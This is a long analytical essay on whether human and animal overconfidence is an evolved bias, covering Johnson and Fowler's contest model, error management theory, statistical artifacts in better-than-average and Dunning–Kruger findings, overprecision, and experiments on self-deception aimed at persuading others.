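Overconfidence also makes up for a flaw in the agents' decision rule in Johnson and Fowler's model. The agents claim a prize whenever they think they are stronger than their rival, regardless of how much the prize is worth or how much a fight would harm them. The main theoretical objection to the model is that an accurate agent could do at least as well as an overconfident one by choosing its fights more sensibly.

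### The same choices without the false belief

An agent with bias k claims the prize when a − ν + k is above zero, where a is its true advantage and ν is its error in judging its rival. This is the same as claiming when

a − ν > −k.

The left-hand side is the advantage perceived by an agent that knows its own strength but still misjudges its rival. If this agent sets its decision threshold at −k, it claims the same prizes as the overconfident agent. Suppose k is 1 and the rival looks 0.4 stronger. The overconfident agent believes it is 0.6 ahead, so it claims. The accurate agent believes it is 0.4 behind, but it also claims because its threshold is −1. Both earn the same against every opponent, so selection cannot favour either.

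The unbiased agents that die out in the model combine an accurate self-image with a threshold of zero, and it is the threshold that puts them at a disadvantage. Consider an agent that sees an even match in an overconfident population. If perception errors are small, its rival is about equally likely to be stronger or weaker. The sums behind the model's 3/2 threshold then apply, and claiming brings on average

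r/2 − 3c/4,

so an accurate agent should claim when r/c exceeds 3/2. This calculation uses the value of the prize, the cost of a fight and the fact that a rival's claim is bad news. A stronger rival always claims but a weaker one does so only half the time, so if the rival claims, the agent's chance of being the stronger one falls from a half to a third. The rule in the model leaves out all of this.

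Johnson and Fowler concede the equivalence in a section of their supplement on risk preferences. They imagine an agent that knows r, c and the distribution of perception errors, and can calculate how likely its rival is to claim the resource and how likely the agent itself is to win. The agent claims the resource if the expected payoff is above the minimum it requires for taking a risk. They show that an overconfident agent behaves as if it were making this calculation and, like van Veelen and Nowak, regard overconfidence as a shortcut.

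The supplement makes the accurate agent look stranger than it is. For an agent that seems weaker than its rival by less than ε, it gives the expected payoff from claiming as r/4 − 3c/4. By that formula, claiming loses on average unless r/c is above 3, so when r/c is 2 an accurate agent would have to enjoy risk to match the overconfident one. But the formula omits the cases in which the agent has overestimated its rival and is really the stronger of the two. Including them gives r/2 − 3c/4, as in the even match. Above a ratio of 3/2, then, an accurate agent that cares only about its average payoff makes the same claims as the overconfident agent, without any taste for risk. (Like the supplement, this treats both directions of error as equally likely whatever the agent sees, which is roughly true when errors are small.)

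### Where a fixed bias does worse

The two agents earn different payoffs when the stakes change. Let c and ε both be 1. When the prize r is 2 and everyone else is overconfident, an agent with a bias of 1 averages 0.52, and no other threshold would earn it more. If r is only 0.25 and rivals are underconfident, as selection would make them at these stakes, an agent that keeps its bias of 1 averages 0.036, while one that raises its threshold from −1 to 1 averages 0.065. The overconfident agent gets the prize in 62 per cent of meetings instead of 26 per cent, but it also loses a fight in 12 per cent of meetings, and it loses more from those defeats than it gains from the extra prizes. If its rivals had also stayed overconfident, the overconfident agent would lose an average of 0.35 per meeting, and an agent that never claimed anything would do better.

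The benefit of adjusting when to fight depends on how much the stakes vary. If the stakes are always similar, an agent whose bias suits them gains nothing by adjusting. But a stag that competes for both grazing and mates needs to be bolder in one kind of contest than in the other, and a single belief about its own strength cannot produce both levels of boldness.

A fixed bias also wastes information about the agent's own strength. Suppose perception errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two agents each face a rival that looks 1 unit stronger than they are. One agent is a standard deviation stronger than average and the other a standard deviation weaker. The strong agent's rival looks exceptionally strong, but most of that is probably error, so the agent has about a 59 per cent chance of being stronger than its rival. The weak agent's rival looks fairly ordinary,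 and the weak agent's chance is about 8 per cent. A bias of 1 leads to the same decision in both cases, whereas an accurate agent could fight in the first and retreat in the second.

Once agents weigh all these things correctly, a bias that rivals cannot see only harms its holder, as in Heifetz and colleagues' contest over a shared resource. Johnson and Fowler's result therefore holds only if something keeps agents using the crude rule.

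### Error management theory

The same issue arises in error management theory, a more general evolutionary account of biased judgement. Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argued that missing a chance to mate reduced a man's number of offspring more than a rejection did. Haselton and Nettle extended the theory to many other biases in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). They argued that selection has biased human judgement for the same reason that manufacturers make smoke alarms oversensitive.

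Haselton and Nettle applied this to people's optimism about themselves. They argued that an inflated belief in success is better than an accurate one if trying and failing does little harm compared with the benefit of succeeding. They pointed out that people overrate themselves mainly on desirable qualities, and that the bias disappears when they rate someone else. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. Haselton and Nettle expected people to be optimistic about their own efforts and wary about everything else, because passing up an opportunity and overlooking a danger are both serious errors.

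But an agent does not need a false belief just because one kind of error does more harm than another. One of Haselton and Nettle's examples is an animal that sees something that may be a snake or a stick. Suppose the animal loses 1 unit by moving away and 51 units if it is bitten. If its beliefs are accurate, it should move away whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. It will flee from many sticks, and an onlooker might conclude that it mistakes them for snakes, although it knows that nearly all the things it flees from are sticks.

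McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to how Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief, which is "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the animal believes there is a snake as soon as it flees. McKay and Efferson instead call behaviour biased if it produces one kind of error more often than another, and a belief biased if it departs systematically from what the evidence supports. The fleeing animal's behaviour is biased, but its beliefs are not. McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory adds little to the standard economic theory of choice under risk if it is only the claim that behaviour should be biased.

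McKay and Efferson think error management theory adds something new if a constraint prevents accurate beliefs. People tend to judge that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does. This is better than expecting it too late, but it would be better still to know when it will arrive and get ready early. If the brain cannot produce an accurate estimate, an early one is the next best thing. One possible constraint is the demands of neural machinery. McKay and Efferson suggest another, which is that the mind may use the same systems for many tasks, so that improving one makes another worse. They note that this idea fits poorly with evolutionary psychologists' usual view of the mind as a set of specialised modules, which selection could improve separately.

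### Behaviour that only looks optimistic

Marshall and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases. They use "outcome bias" to mean a tendency to choose badly, which is suboptimal by definition. A cognitive bias is a distorted belief, and it can be part of an optimal system if the rest of the system compensates for it. They conclude that an evolutionary theory of these biases has to model the mechanisms that produce decisions and how those mechanisms limit what selection can achieve. Johnson and Fowler assume one such mechanism, in which an individual claims a resource when it believes it is stronger, and let only the bias evolve.

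A bad choice can also be hard to recognise. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe conditions in which the best behaviour looks too optimistic. In one case, an animal must survive many days before it can breed, in a place that is either always safe or always dangerous. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this case.

| | Daily survival if safe | Daily survival if dangerous | Average chance of surviving 1 day | Average chance of surviving 100 days |
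|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| **Cautious** | 99% | 95% | 97% | 19% |

The animal is equally likely to be in a safe place or a dangerous one, and it cannot tell which. It should be cautious over a single day but bold over a hundred, because over that long it will almost certainly die in a dangerous place whatever it does, so only its behaviour in a safe place matters. A researcher who watched the bold animal for a day would think it underestimated the danger, even if it knew that the chance of danger was exactly one half.

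Even a detailed model of how decisions form may not answer this question. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* simulates individuals who gather evidence until it tips them towards one of two choices, and whose starting points evolve. When one error was worse than the other, individuals acting alone or in small cooperative groups evolved to start closer to the choice that avoided it. Large groups evolved no such bias, because they pooled enough information to avoid both errors. In Johnson and Fowler's model, too, the bias shrinks as agents get better information. But starting closer to one choice is mathematically the same as needing less evidence for it and more for the other, so the bias in the simulation could represent either a distorted initial belief or an accurate agent's different standards of evidence.

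### The case for a biased belief

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson and colleagues accept that an agent with good enough information could manage its errors through cautious behaviour alone. They reply that real brains often lack this information and would find the calculations demanding. They give four reasons why selection might have produced a biased belief instead:

- It may take less energy to build or run.
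- It may allow faster decisions.
- It may be easier to evolve from existing mental machinery.
- It may be the best improvement within reach, if a better design would require intermediate steps that reduce fitness.

The first two reasons are strong when the alternative to overconfidence is an agent that calculates the expected payoff of every fight, but weaker when it is an accurate agent with a fixed low threshold. The overconfident agent needs one number, its bias k, and the accurate agent also needs one, its threshold −k. Neither has to know r or c, and neither decides faster. An accurate agent with a fixed threshold can therefore do what Johnson and colleagues say biased agents can do, which is make equally effective decisions with much less information.

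The other two reasons could favour a biased belief over a fixed threshold, depending on how brains work. If many decisions share one threshold but each uses its own estimate of ability, inflating the estimate for fighting may be easier than changing the threshold for every decision. If many decisions share one estimate of ability, inflating it will also distort choices about whom to court, what to attempt or when to rest, so lowering the threshold for fighting would do less damage. Johnson and colleagues do not show which arrangement is more common.

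They also cite evidence that people are poor at the kind of inference an ideal reasoner would make. This supports the idea that there are constraints, but it doesn't show that people's errors tend to be in the useful direction. A constraint could just as well produce random errors or a harmful bias.

### Does people's optimism follow costs and benefits?

Error management theory predicts that people will be most optimistic when they would lose little by trying and could gain a lot. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, compared this prediction with research on unrealistic optimism and found little support for it.

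She argues that overconfidence could at most make it easier to take a risk that was worth taking anyway. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of success but thinks it is 40 per cent. If the reward for success is large enough to make trying worthwhile, then trying is also worthwhile for someone who knows the chance is 20 per cent.

Much of the evidence for optimism also doesn't measure behaviour. People who think they are less likely than average to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets, or may see no need to. Studies that have looked at behaviour have mixed results. During an influenza outbreak at a college, students who were unrealistically optimistic about their risk had weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. But a 1992 study of HIV-positive men linked optimism about AIDS to healthier behaviour, though Jefferson questions its measure of optimism. Haselton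 and Nettle had suggested that people are optimistic about health because they overrate their own efforts to protect it. The influenza study suggests that some people are instead optimistic that they can do without such efforts.

Optimism can also increase the loss from failure, as when someone who overrates the chances of a new business keeps putting money and time into it. This cannot happen in Johnson and Fowler's model, because every fight has the same cost, c.

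The known influences on optimism have little to do with costs and benefits. People are less optimistic when an event seems common or when they expect to have to justify their predictions. They are more optimistic when they can easily picture a typical victim who is unlike them. Jefferson allows that costs and benefits might also matter, but she found no compelling evidence that they do. The effect of having to justify a prediction also counts against the idea that a constraint prevents accurate beliefs. If people become more realistic when they expect to be questioned, they can apparently form a more realistic estimate, though it may take effort.

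These objections are stronger against error management as an explanation of general optimism than against Johnson and Fowler's model, where overconfidence leads directly to a particular action. A supporter could also reply that optimism evolved for more immediate choices and now leads to errors on questions about careers and disease. Jefferson accepts that this is possible, but Haselton and Nettle explicitly included modern goals such as success in college. A few harmful cases would not refute the theory either, because selection depends on the overall effect.

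### How to tell a belief from a threshold

We cannot tell from a single fight why someone chose to fight, but we could from several kinds of observation together. The table shows four contestants who each have a true 40 per cent chance of beating a particular rival. As before, a win is worth V and a loss is worth −C. In the last column, an experimenter offers each contestant a bonus, which they can choose to receive either if they win the fight or if a coin lands heads.

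| Contestant | Fights if V/C is above | Honest estimate of chance | Bets on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, weighs the stakes correctly | 1.5 | 40% | The coin |
| Believes the chance is 60% | 0.67 | 60% | Winning |
| Accurate, but values the prize at 2.25 times its worth | 0.67 | 40% | The coin |
| Accurate, always fights if the chance is above 35% | Any value | 40% | The coin |

Changing the stakes identifies the contestant with the fixed rule, who fights even for a worthless prize. It does not distinguish the contestant with the inflated belief from the one who overvalues the prize. If the false belief always multiplies the perceived odds of winning by 2.25, these two will make the same choices against every rival and at every stake.

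The bet separates them because the bonus is the same either way and the value of the original prize plays no part. Paying for accurate estimates also separates them. For example, an experimenter could score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and pay 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the result. Someone who thinks the chance of winning is 40 per cent then expects 0.76 for reporting 40 per cent and 0.72 for reporting 60 per cent. Another test is to tell contestants their true chance. If they believe it, the one with the inflated estimate should become more cautious, and the others should behave as before.

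Researchers need to measure both what people report and which fights they choose, because the part of the mind that produces the reports may not influence the choices. With animals, researchers can observe only choices, and Marshall and colleagues point out that evidence is hard to collect because cognitive biases are subjective.

Some studies have come close to demonstrating other biases in belief. McKay and Efferson consider the work on sexual interest suggestive because it measured judgements instead of advances. In one experiment, hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk, and male observers saw more sexual intent in the woman than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversation, so at least one seems to have been biased. However, men and women might have had different earlier experiences that justified different expectations.

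McKay and Efferson also propose a clearer test of whether people believe in streaks. In it, players know that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. If the first two are hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 are hits, so an accurate player should guess a miss. Guessing another hit loses money on average, and that choice is hard to explain without a false belief.

Efferson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in a single experiment. They first modelled people who receive private clues about which of two situations they are in and also see what others have chosen. In the model, unequal error costs strongly affected choices even when beliefs were accurate. A bias in reading the clues pulled beliefs steadily away from the truth only if people also thought the clues were much less reliable than they were. The experiment followed the same design. The researchers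 varied the costs of the two errors and used a prompt meant to trigger hyperactive agency detection, a tendency to see someone's intentions behind events. The costs changed people's choices as expected, but the prompt had no detectable effect.

This result only weakly favours the shifted threshold. The prompt may have failed to trigger the bias, and according to the model, the effects of a modest bias could be hard to detect. The experiment also concerned a belief about the outside world, so it did not test whether people who enter contests too readily overestimate their own chance of winning.

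## Is measured human overconfidence a real bias or a statistical artifact?

Evolutionary accounts of overconfidence all try to explain why people overrate themselves, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from drivers. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked groups of drivers to compare themselves with the others in the room, and 77 per cent of the Swedish drivers thought they drove more safely than the median driver. Writers usually treat such figures as proof of error, because only half of a group can be in its top half, but Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this inference is mistaken.

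### How most people can rank themselves above average without error

Suppose that drivers fall into three equally large groups, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20. At first, nobody knows which group they belong to. By the end of the period, 60 per cent of drivers have had no accident. The chance that one of these drivers belongs to the safest group is

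(19/20) / (33/80 + 7/16 + 19/20) = 76/144,

or about 53 per cent. Each of them can correctly say that they are probably in the safest third, so a majority places itself in the top third without anyone making a mistake.

Drivers who had an accident put their chance of being in the safest group at only 4 per cent. The average estimate across all drivers is exactly one third, as it should be. The population looks overconfident only because a ranking does not show how unsure people are.

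By this reasoning, almost any majority could rate themselves above the median without bias. If 98 people in a hundred each see a 51 per cent chance of being in the top half, and the other two know they are in the bottom half, the average estimated chance is just under 50 per cent. It is also unclear what people mean when they rank themselves. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) describes a woman who is unsure of her reaction time and could reasonably place herself in the sixth, seventh or eighth decile of the population, depending on whether she goes by her mean, median or most likely time.

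The same argument can also explain why people tend to rank themselves low on difficult skills. Most people who try to juggle drop the balls, so most of them may reasonably conclude that they are worse than average.

Benoît and Dubra do not claim that people judge themselves accurately, only that the usual data cannot settle the matter. Rankings do reveal a bias if too many people are too sure of too high a rank. Suppose a share x of the population sees at least a chance q of being in the top fraction y. The average estimate is then at least qx, so accurate reasoning requires that

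qx ≤ y.

If "safer than the median" means a chance of at least one half, Svenson's Swedish drivers pass this test, since 77 per cent rated themselves safer than the median and 0.5 × 0.77 is less than 0.5. His American drivers fail it for skill, because 82.5 per cent placed themselves in the top 30 per cent and 0.5 × 0.825 is about 0.41, which is more than 0.3. But Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) point out in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* that the Americans may have been ranking themselves by their average expected skill, which would make even this result consistent with accurate reasoning.

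### Why the error changes direction with difficulty

Moore and Healy attribute both overestimation and overplacement to gaps in people's knowledge. After a quiz, a student has a rough idea of her own score and a much vaguer idea of everyone else's, so she fills the gaps with what she expected beforehand.

In their model, a score is the sum of two parts: how easy the quiz is, and how well this student does relative to others. These have variances v₁ and v₂. Her gut feeling y about her score contains a random error with variance v₃. If she expected a score of 5, Bayes's rule gives these estimates:

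Own score: 5 + (y − 5)(v₁ + v₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

Another student's score: 5 + (y − 5)v₁/(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

The second fraction is smaller, so her estimate for others stays closer to 5. If the variances are 5, 3 and 2, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9. A student whose gut feeling is right estimates 8.2 for herself and 7 for others, so she underestimates her own score but thinks she did better than the others. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, she estimates 1.8 for herself and 3 for others, so she overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than the others.

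Moore and Healy tested this by giving 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each. Before and after each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for accurate probabilities. The table shows their average scores and errors just after taking a quiz. Overplacement in the table is the lead they believed they had over the other participant, minus their actual lead.

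| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual score** | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| **Overestimation** | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| **Overplacement** | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

Before the quizzes, participants expected an average score of 5.36 for both themselves and the other person, so they did not start out believing that they were better. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64.

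These results fit poorly with the idea of a general upward bias. In an experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. An agent with a fixed tendency to overrate itself would have overestimated its chances in this contest, as in any other.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overrated themselves, while the best performers underrated themselves. They concluded that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill.

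Luck can produce the same pattern even if everyone knows their own skill exactly. Suppose a test score is the sum of skill and luck, and that both follow the same normal distribution. People who score 20 points below average are, on average, 10 points less skilled than average and 10 points unlucky. They predicted a score 10 points below average based on their skill, so they seem to have overrated themselves by 10. People who score 20 points above average predicted 10 above, so they seem to have underrated themselves by 10. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme result are usually less extreme on any other measure, including their own predictions.

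Correcting for this requires a measure of skill that luck on the test does not affect. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) used grade point averages as this measure for economics students who predicted their grade on an exam. After the correction, less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker, so the pattern is only partly a statistical artifact.

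The real part of overconfidence may come from doubt rather than from a wish to think well of oneself. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (2017), Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel had 410 people in Paris and Montreal solve anagrams in a game with three levels. The players were underconfident about the easy first level and overconfident about the harder ones. They propose that a person who is unsure of a belief imagines an objection to it, which lowers a high estimate and raises a low one.

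These errors seem to have lost the players money. Anyone who passed the first level could stop with 10 euros or go on to the second. Passing the second level was worth 14 euros and the option to try for 26, while failing it left them with 4. About three quarters went on, and fewer than a third of those succeeded. Players of middling ability earned 7.70 euros on average, but would have averaged about 9.20 if everyone who passed the first level had stopped there. Some may have gone on because they enjoyed the game or liked the risk, so the loss does not by itself prove that they misjudged their chances.

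### Mistaken without being irrational

Calibration studies usually ask people questions with two possible answers and compare their confidence with the share they get right. Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* describes one such test, in which 200 people judged which of two American cities was larger. They were 75 per cent confident on average and right 45 per cent of the time.

Dorst argues that miscalibrated people are not necessarily irrational. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. Before the first toss, the rational confidence in heads is 60 per cent for each toss, but either all the tosses will land heads or none will, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated. Similarly, a student may be confidently wrong because her geography textbook is outdated. Dorst argues that researchers should work out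 how far a rational person would depart from calibration on a given test, and compare people's actual results with that.

The city test probably contained misleading questions, since random guessing would have got 50 per cent right. People may have relied on a cue that usually works, such as how famous a city is, and failed on pairs where it doesn't.

For the evolutionary models, though, accuracy matters more than rationality. An animal that loses a fight because of misleading evidence is injured even if its confidence was rational. Dorst's point that errors on one set of questions may not represent errors in general is still useful for these models. Selection acts on the average result over all the contests that agents actually meet, and performance on hard or misleading questions chosen by a researcher is weak evidence about that average.

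### Tests that accurate people should pass

Benoît, Dubra and Moore designed experiments that could reveal real overplacement. In one, 129 people chose between betting on their rank in an easy mathematics and logic quiz and betting on a random draw, with 10 dollars at stake. When the draw offered a 50 per cent chance, 74 per cent bet that they would be in the top half. As in the driving example, this is consistent with accurate beliefs. The other two choices were stricter tests of overplacement.

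| Bet on own rank | Share who chose it | Most that accurate beliefs allow | Share of these who succeeded | Least that accurate beliefs allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top half, instead of a 60% draw** | 64% | 83% | 55% | 60% |
| **Top 30%, instead of a 50% draw** | 52% | 60% | 33% | 50% |

The 2009 version of the paper used only the number of people who chose each bet and found no evidence of overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) added the participants' actual ranks. The shortfall in the top row could easily be due to chance, but a shortfall as large as the one in the bottom row would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if people had accurate beliefs.

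In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of being in the top half on a similar quiz, under rules that made honesty the best strategy. Their average estimate should have been 50 per cent, or at most 52 because of rounding, but it was 67. Of those who put their chance at 80 per cent or more, 58 per cent placed in the top half.

This experiment also supports part of Kruger and Dunning's conclusion. Students who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71 per cent chance of reaching the top half, and 71 per cent of them did. Those who got three or four right were almost as confident, but only about 40 per cent of them reached it. Luck in the final quiz cannot explain this gap, because the students were grouped by their practice scores.

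These results may exaggerate the bias. In the second experiment, overstating their chance by 30 percentage points cost students less than 54 cents on average, so those who wanted to look confident could do so for little money. People may also enjoy betting on themselves. The published version (2015) therefore concludes that accurate people "who care only about money" could not have produced the data.

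The quiz in the first experiment was also a poor way to identify the top 30 per cent. Of the 129 participants, 21 got all 20 questions right and another 33 got 19, so one wrong answer could decide whether someone was in the top 39. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that people might appear overconfident in their test because they misjudged how well the quiz would measure ability, even if they did not overrate their own ability.

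The first experiment also tested whether people become more overconfident when they have more reason to want to do well. Some participants read that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. This lowered their average score from 18 to 16.6 but did not affect their bets, which should have become bolder if overplacement came from a desire to be better than others.

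Other careful tests have given mixed results. According to Benoît and colleagues, Merkle and Weber (2011) found overplacement with a method that accounted for the driving argument, as did Burks and co-authors in a study of truck drivers. Clark and Friesen (2008) did not find it, and neither did Moore and Healy.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) found overplacement outside the laboratory, among managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned their rank each time. The managers still predicted better ranks than they went on to achieve, and they remembered their past ranks as better than they had been. Those with more flattering memories also made more overconfident predictions, which is consistent with Bénabou and Tirole's model of selective forgetting. This is stronger evidence than the results of a single quiz because the managers had money at stake and plenty of feedback.

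### Overprecision

Overprecision varies less with the task. In Moore and Healy's experiment, people gave ranges of scores that they were about 90 per cent sure contained the true score, but the ranges contained it only 73 per cent of the time. The figure was 55 per cent before they took the quiz and 86 per cent afterwards. People were too certain on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and about others' scores as well as their own. In a post, Dorst and Mandelkern call overprecision one of the most robust findings in research on judgement.

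People might give narrow ranges because wide ones are uninformative. A range of one to 20,000 kilometres for the length of the Nile, for example, would be correct but useless. But a wish to be informative cannot easily explain Moore and Healy's result, because their participants gave a probability for each possible score and earned the most by reporting those probabilities honestly.

Augenblick, Backus and colleagues (2025), in *Real and Assumed Information*, propose that people are too certain because they settle on one interpretation of the evidence and ignore others. In their example, a person hears a report from one of two news sources. One source is right 80 per cent of the time and the other only 50 per cent, no better than chance, and each is equally likely to be the reliable one. Someone who assumes that the report came from the reliable source will be 80 per cent confident in it.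 Someone who considers both possibilities will be 65 per cent confident, which matches how often such reports are right.

Augenblick and colleagues show that people who rely on one interpretation of the data are too certain on average, although a person who assumes that the source is worthless will be too unsure, at 50 per cent. More data tends to increase confidence, while thinking of another way to interpret the data tends to reduce it. In a companion paper, they present evidence that ignoring alternative interpretations leads to overprecision, or excessive certainty. On this account, overprecision comes from the limits of thought and need not benefit anyone.

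Too much certainty may also make other errors harder to correct. In Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner's model (*Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, 2026), excess certainty distorts how people revise their beliefs.

Other errors can look like overprecision. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, had people watch draws of red and blue balls from an urn and report how likely they thought each possible mixture was. In a model that allowed for many biases at once, all but base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to earlier beliefs) averaged out across the population, though individuals differed widely. Overprecision may be weak in this task because people know exactly how the evidence arises and so have few other interpretations to overlook.

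### The kind of overconfidence a contest requires

Overprecision is the best-established of the three errors, but Johnson and Fowler's model requires overplacement. Its agents must, on average across their contests, overrate their strength relative to the rivals they meet. There is some good evidence that people do this, but it comes mainly from easy quizzes and one group of managers, and people often underrate themselves relative to others when a task is hard.

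Asking contestants only whether they expect to win would not settle the question. In the model's earlier numerical example, an overconfident agent believes it is the stronger one in about 74 per cent of its meetings. But by Benoît and Dubra's reasoning, 74 per cent of unbiased contestants could also think they will probably win. Researchers would have to ask all the contestants to estimate their chance of winning, which should average 50 per cent, and compare these estimates with the results.

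Overprecision cannot replace overplacement in Johnson and Fowler's model, because it makes an agent too sure of losing as well as of winning. If the prize is worth three times the harm from a defeat, an agent should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 25 per cent. An overprecise agent with a 30 per cent chance might estimate it at 20 per cent and retreat. If a defeat does three times as much harm as the prize is worth, the threshold is 75 per cent, and an overprecise agent with a 70 per cent chance might estimate it at 80 per cent and fight. Overprecision therefore makes agents too timid when the prize outweighs the harm from defeat and too bold when the harm outweighs the prize, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

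## Do self-deceived people persuade others better?

Quiz scores and bets can show that people overrate themselves, but not why. Trivers's theory that self-deception serves to deceive others predicts that people should overrate themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and that doing so should make them more persuasive. Researchers have tested both predictions and found stronger evidence for the first.

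### More confident with someone to persuade

The most direct test of the first prediction is Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants, the contestants, that they could earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers face to face that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

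The contestants estimated their chance at 62.0 per cent on average, and the others estimated theirs at 57.8 per cent. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50 per cent, so both groups were overconfident on average, and the prospect of persuading someone added about four percentage points.

This difference was barely significant, and was not significant without one person in the comparison group who estimated 5 per cent. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people, the gap was larger, at 60.8 per cent against 54.4 per cent.

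The payment rule gave people little reason to be careful. The prize for an accurate estimate was only 3 euros, so overstating an honest belief by four points cost about a quarter of a cent on average. Some contestants may have written down the claim they planned to make later. However, they knew that no other participant would see the estimate, and the second experiment found no sign that people were trying to look consistent to the experimenter.

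People also come to believe claims about the wider world when they have to argue for them. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign teams at random to defend or oppose a motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and then privately estimated the chance that relevant factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, the statement concerned how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

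Debaters who had to defend a motion gave answers about seven points more favourable to it than debaters who had to oppose it. They were also six points more confident that the motion's defenders would win in other rooms, where their own skill could not matter. Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either. Factual beliefs shifted by about four points among experienced debaters, compared with ten among the others, but experience made no difference to confidence in one's side.

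Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tested written persuasion. Some participants had an incentive to judge their own test performance accurately, and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade overestimated their performance more. When they could gather information about their performance, they also searched in ways that tended to bring good news. Part of the difference may be because the accuracy group had a reason to judge itself more carefully.

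Schwardmann and colleagues compared the sizes of these effects. In Soldà and colleagues' sample of 600 online workers, expecting to persuade others raised estimates by about 0.65 of a correct answer, on a scale up to 31. That is 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the two Munich experiments and about 0.25 for the debaters' two measures of belief. Older experiments on bargaining and financial advice reported much larger effects, often around one standard deviation. But when Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated one of the bargaining experiments in 2019, they found effects about half the original size.

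### Motive or by-product

These shifts in belief could occur even if they did not serve persuasion, because preparing a case fills a person's mind with arguments for one side, and the person may not allow for this imbalance. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others, and that convincing oneself is a by-product. In the Scientific American article *Living a Lie*, Mercier also called the concept of self-deception misleading, because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another part.

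The debaters' results partly support this. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether these shifts are a strategy or a by-product.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of wanting to persuade others from the effect of going through the arguments. They planned to pay some people to write persuasive messages about a social issue and others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If summarising changes beliefs just as much, the wish to persuade is not needed to explain the change. They published the paper in 2025 as *Self-persuasion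 does not imply self-deception*.

The by-product explanation fits the Munich contestants less well, because they gave their estimates soon after hearing about the interviews and had no case to research. In a 2017 working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that the prospect of an interview had a stronger effect on people who believed that confidence helps in interviews. They found no evidence that contestants were trying to avoid guilt about lying or were thinking wishfully. These results support a persuasion motive, although the researchers call the evidence only suggestive in the published article.

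People also distort their judgements when they have nobody to persuade. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, showed 663 people images that blended a face with a scene and asked which was dominant. The participants then judged the images again after seeing a partner's bet on each one. Although the bets were right only half the time, people who earned a bonus from correct bets tended to change their answers to agree with them, and people who lost money from correct bets tended to change theirs to disagree. They did this mostly when the image was ambiguous, and it lowered their earnings. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues linked this to people's sense that their own performance was unstable, rather than to social concerns. Self-deception therefore seems to have other sources as well, so finding it in someone does not show that its purpose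 is to persuade.

### Does confidence persuade?

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested the second prediction with 73 first-year students in London. After their first tutorial, when nearly all were strangers, the students predicted the grade and rank that they and each classmate would get for the next assignment. They did this again about six weeks later, and earned a pound for each exactly correct prediction.

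Among students who performed equally well, those who rated themselves higher also received higher ratings from their classmates. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks in the first week, and 0.40 and 0.47 six weeks later.

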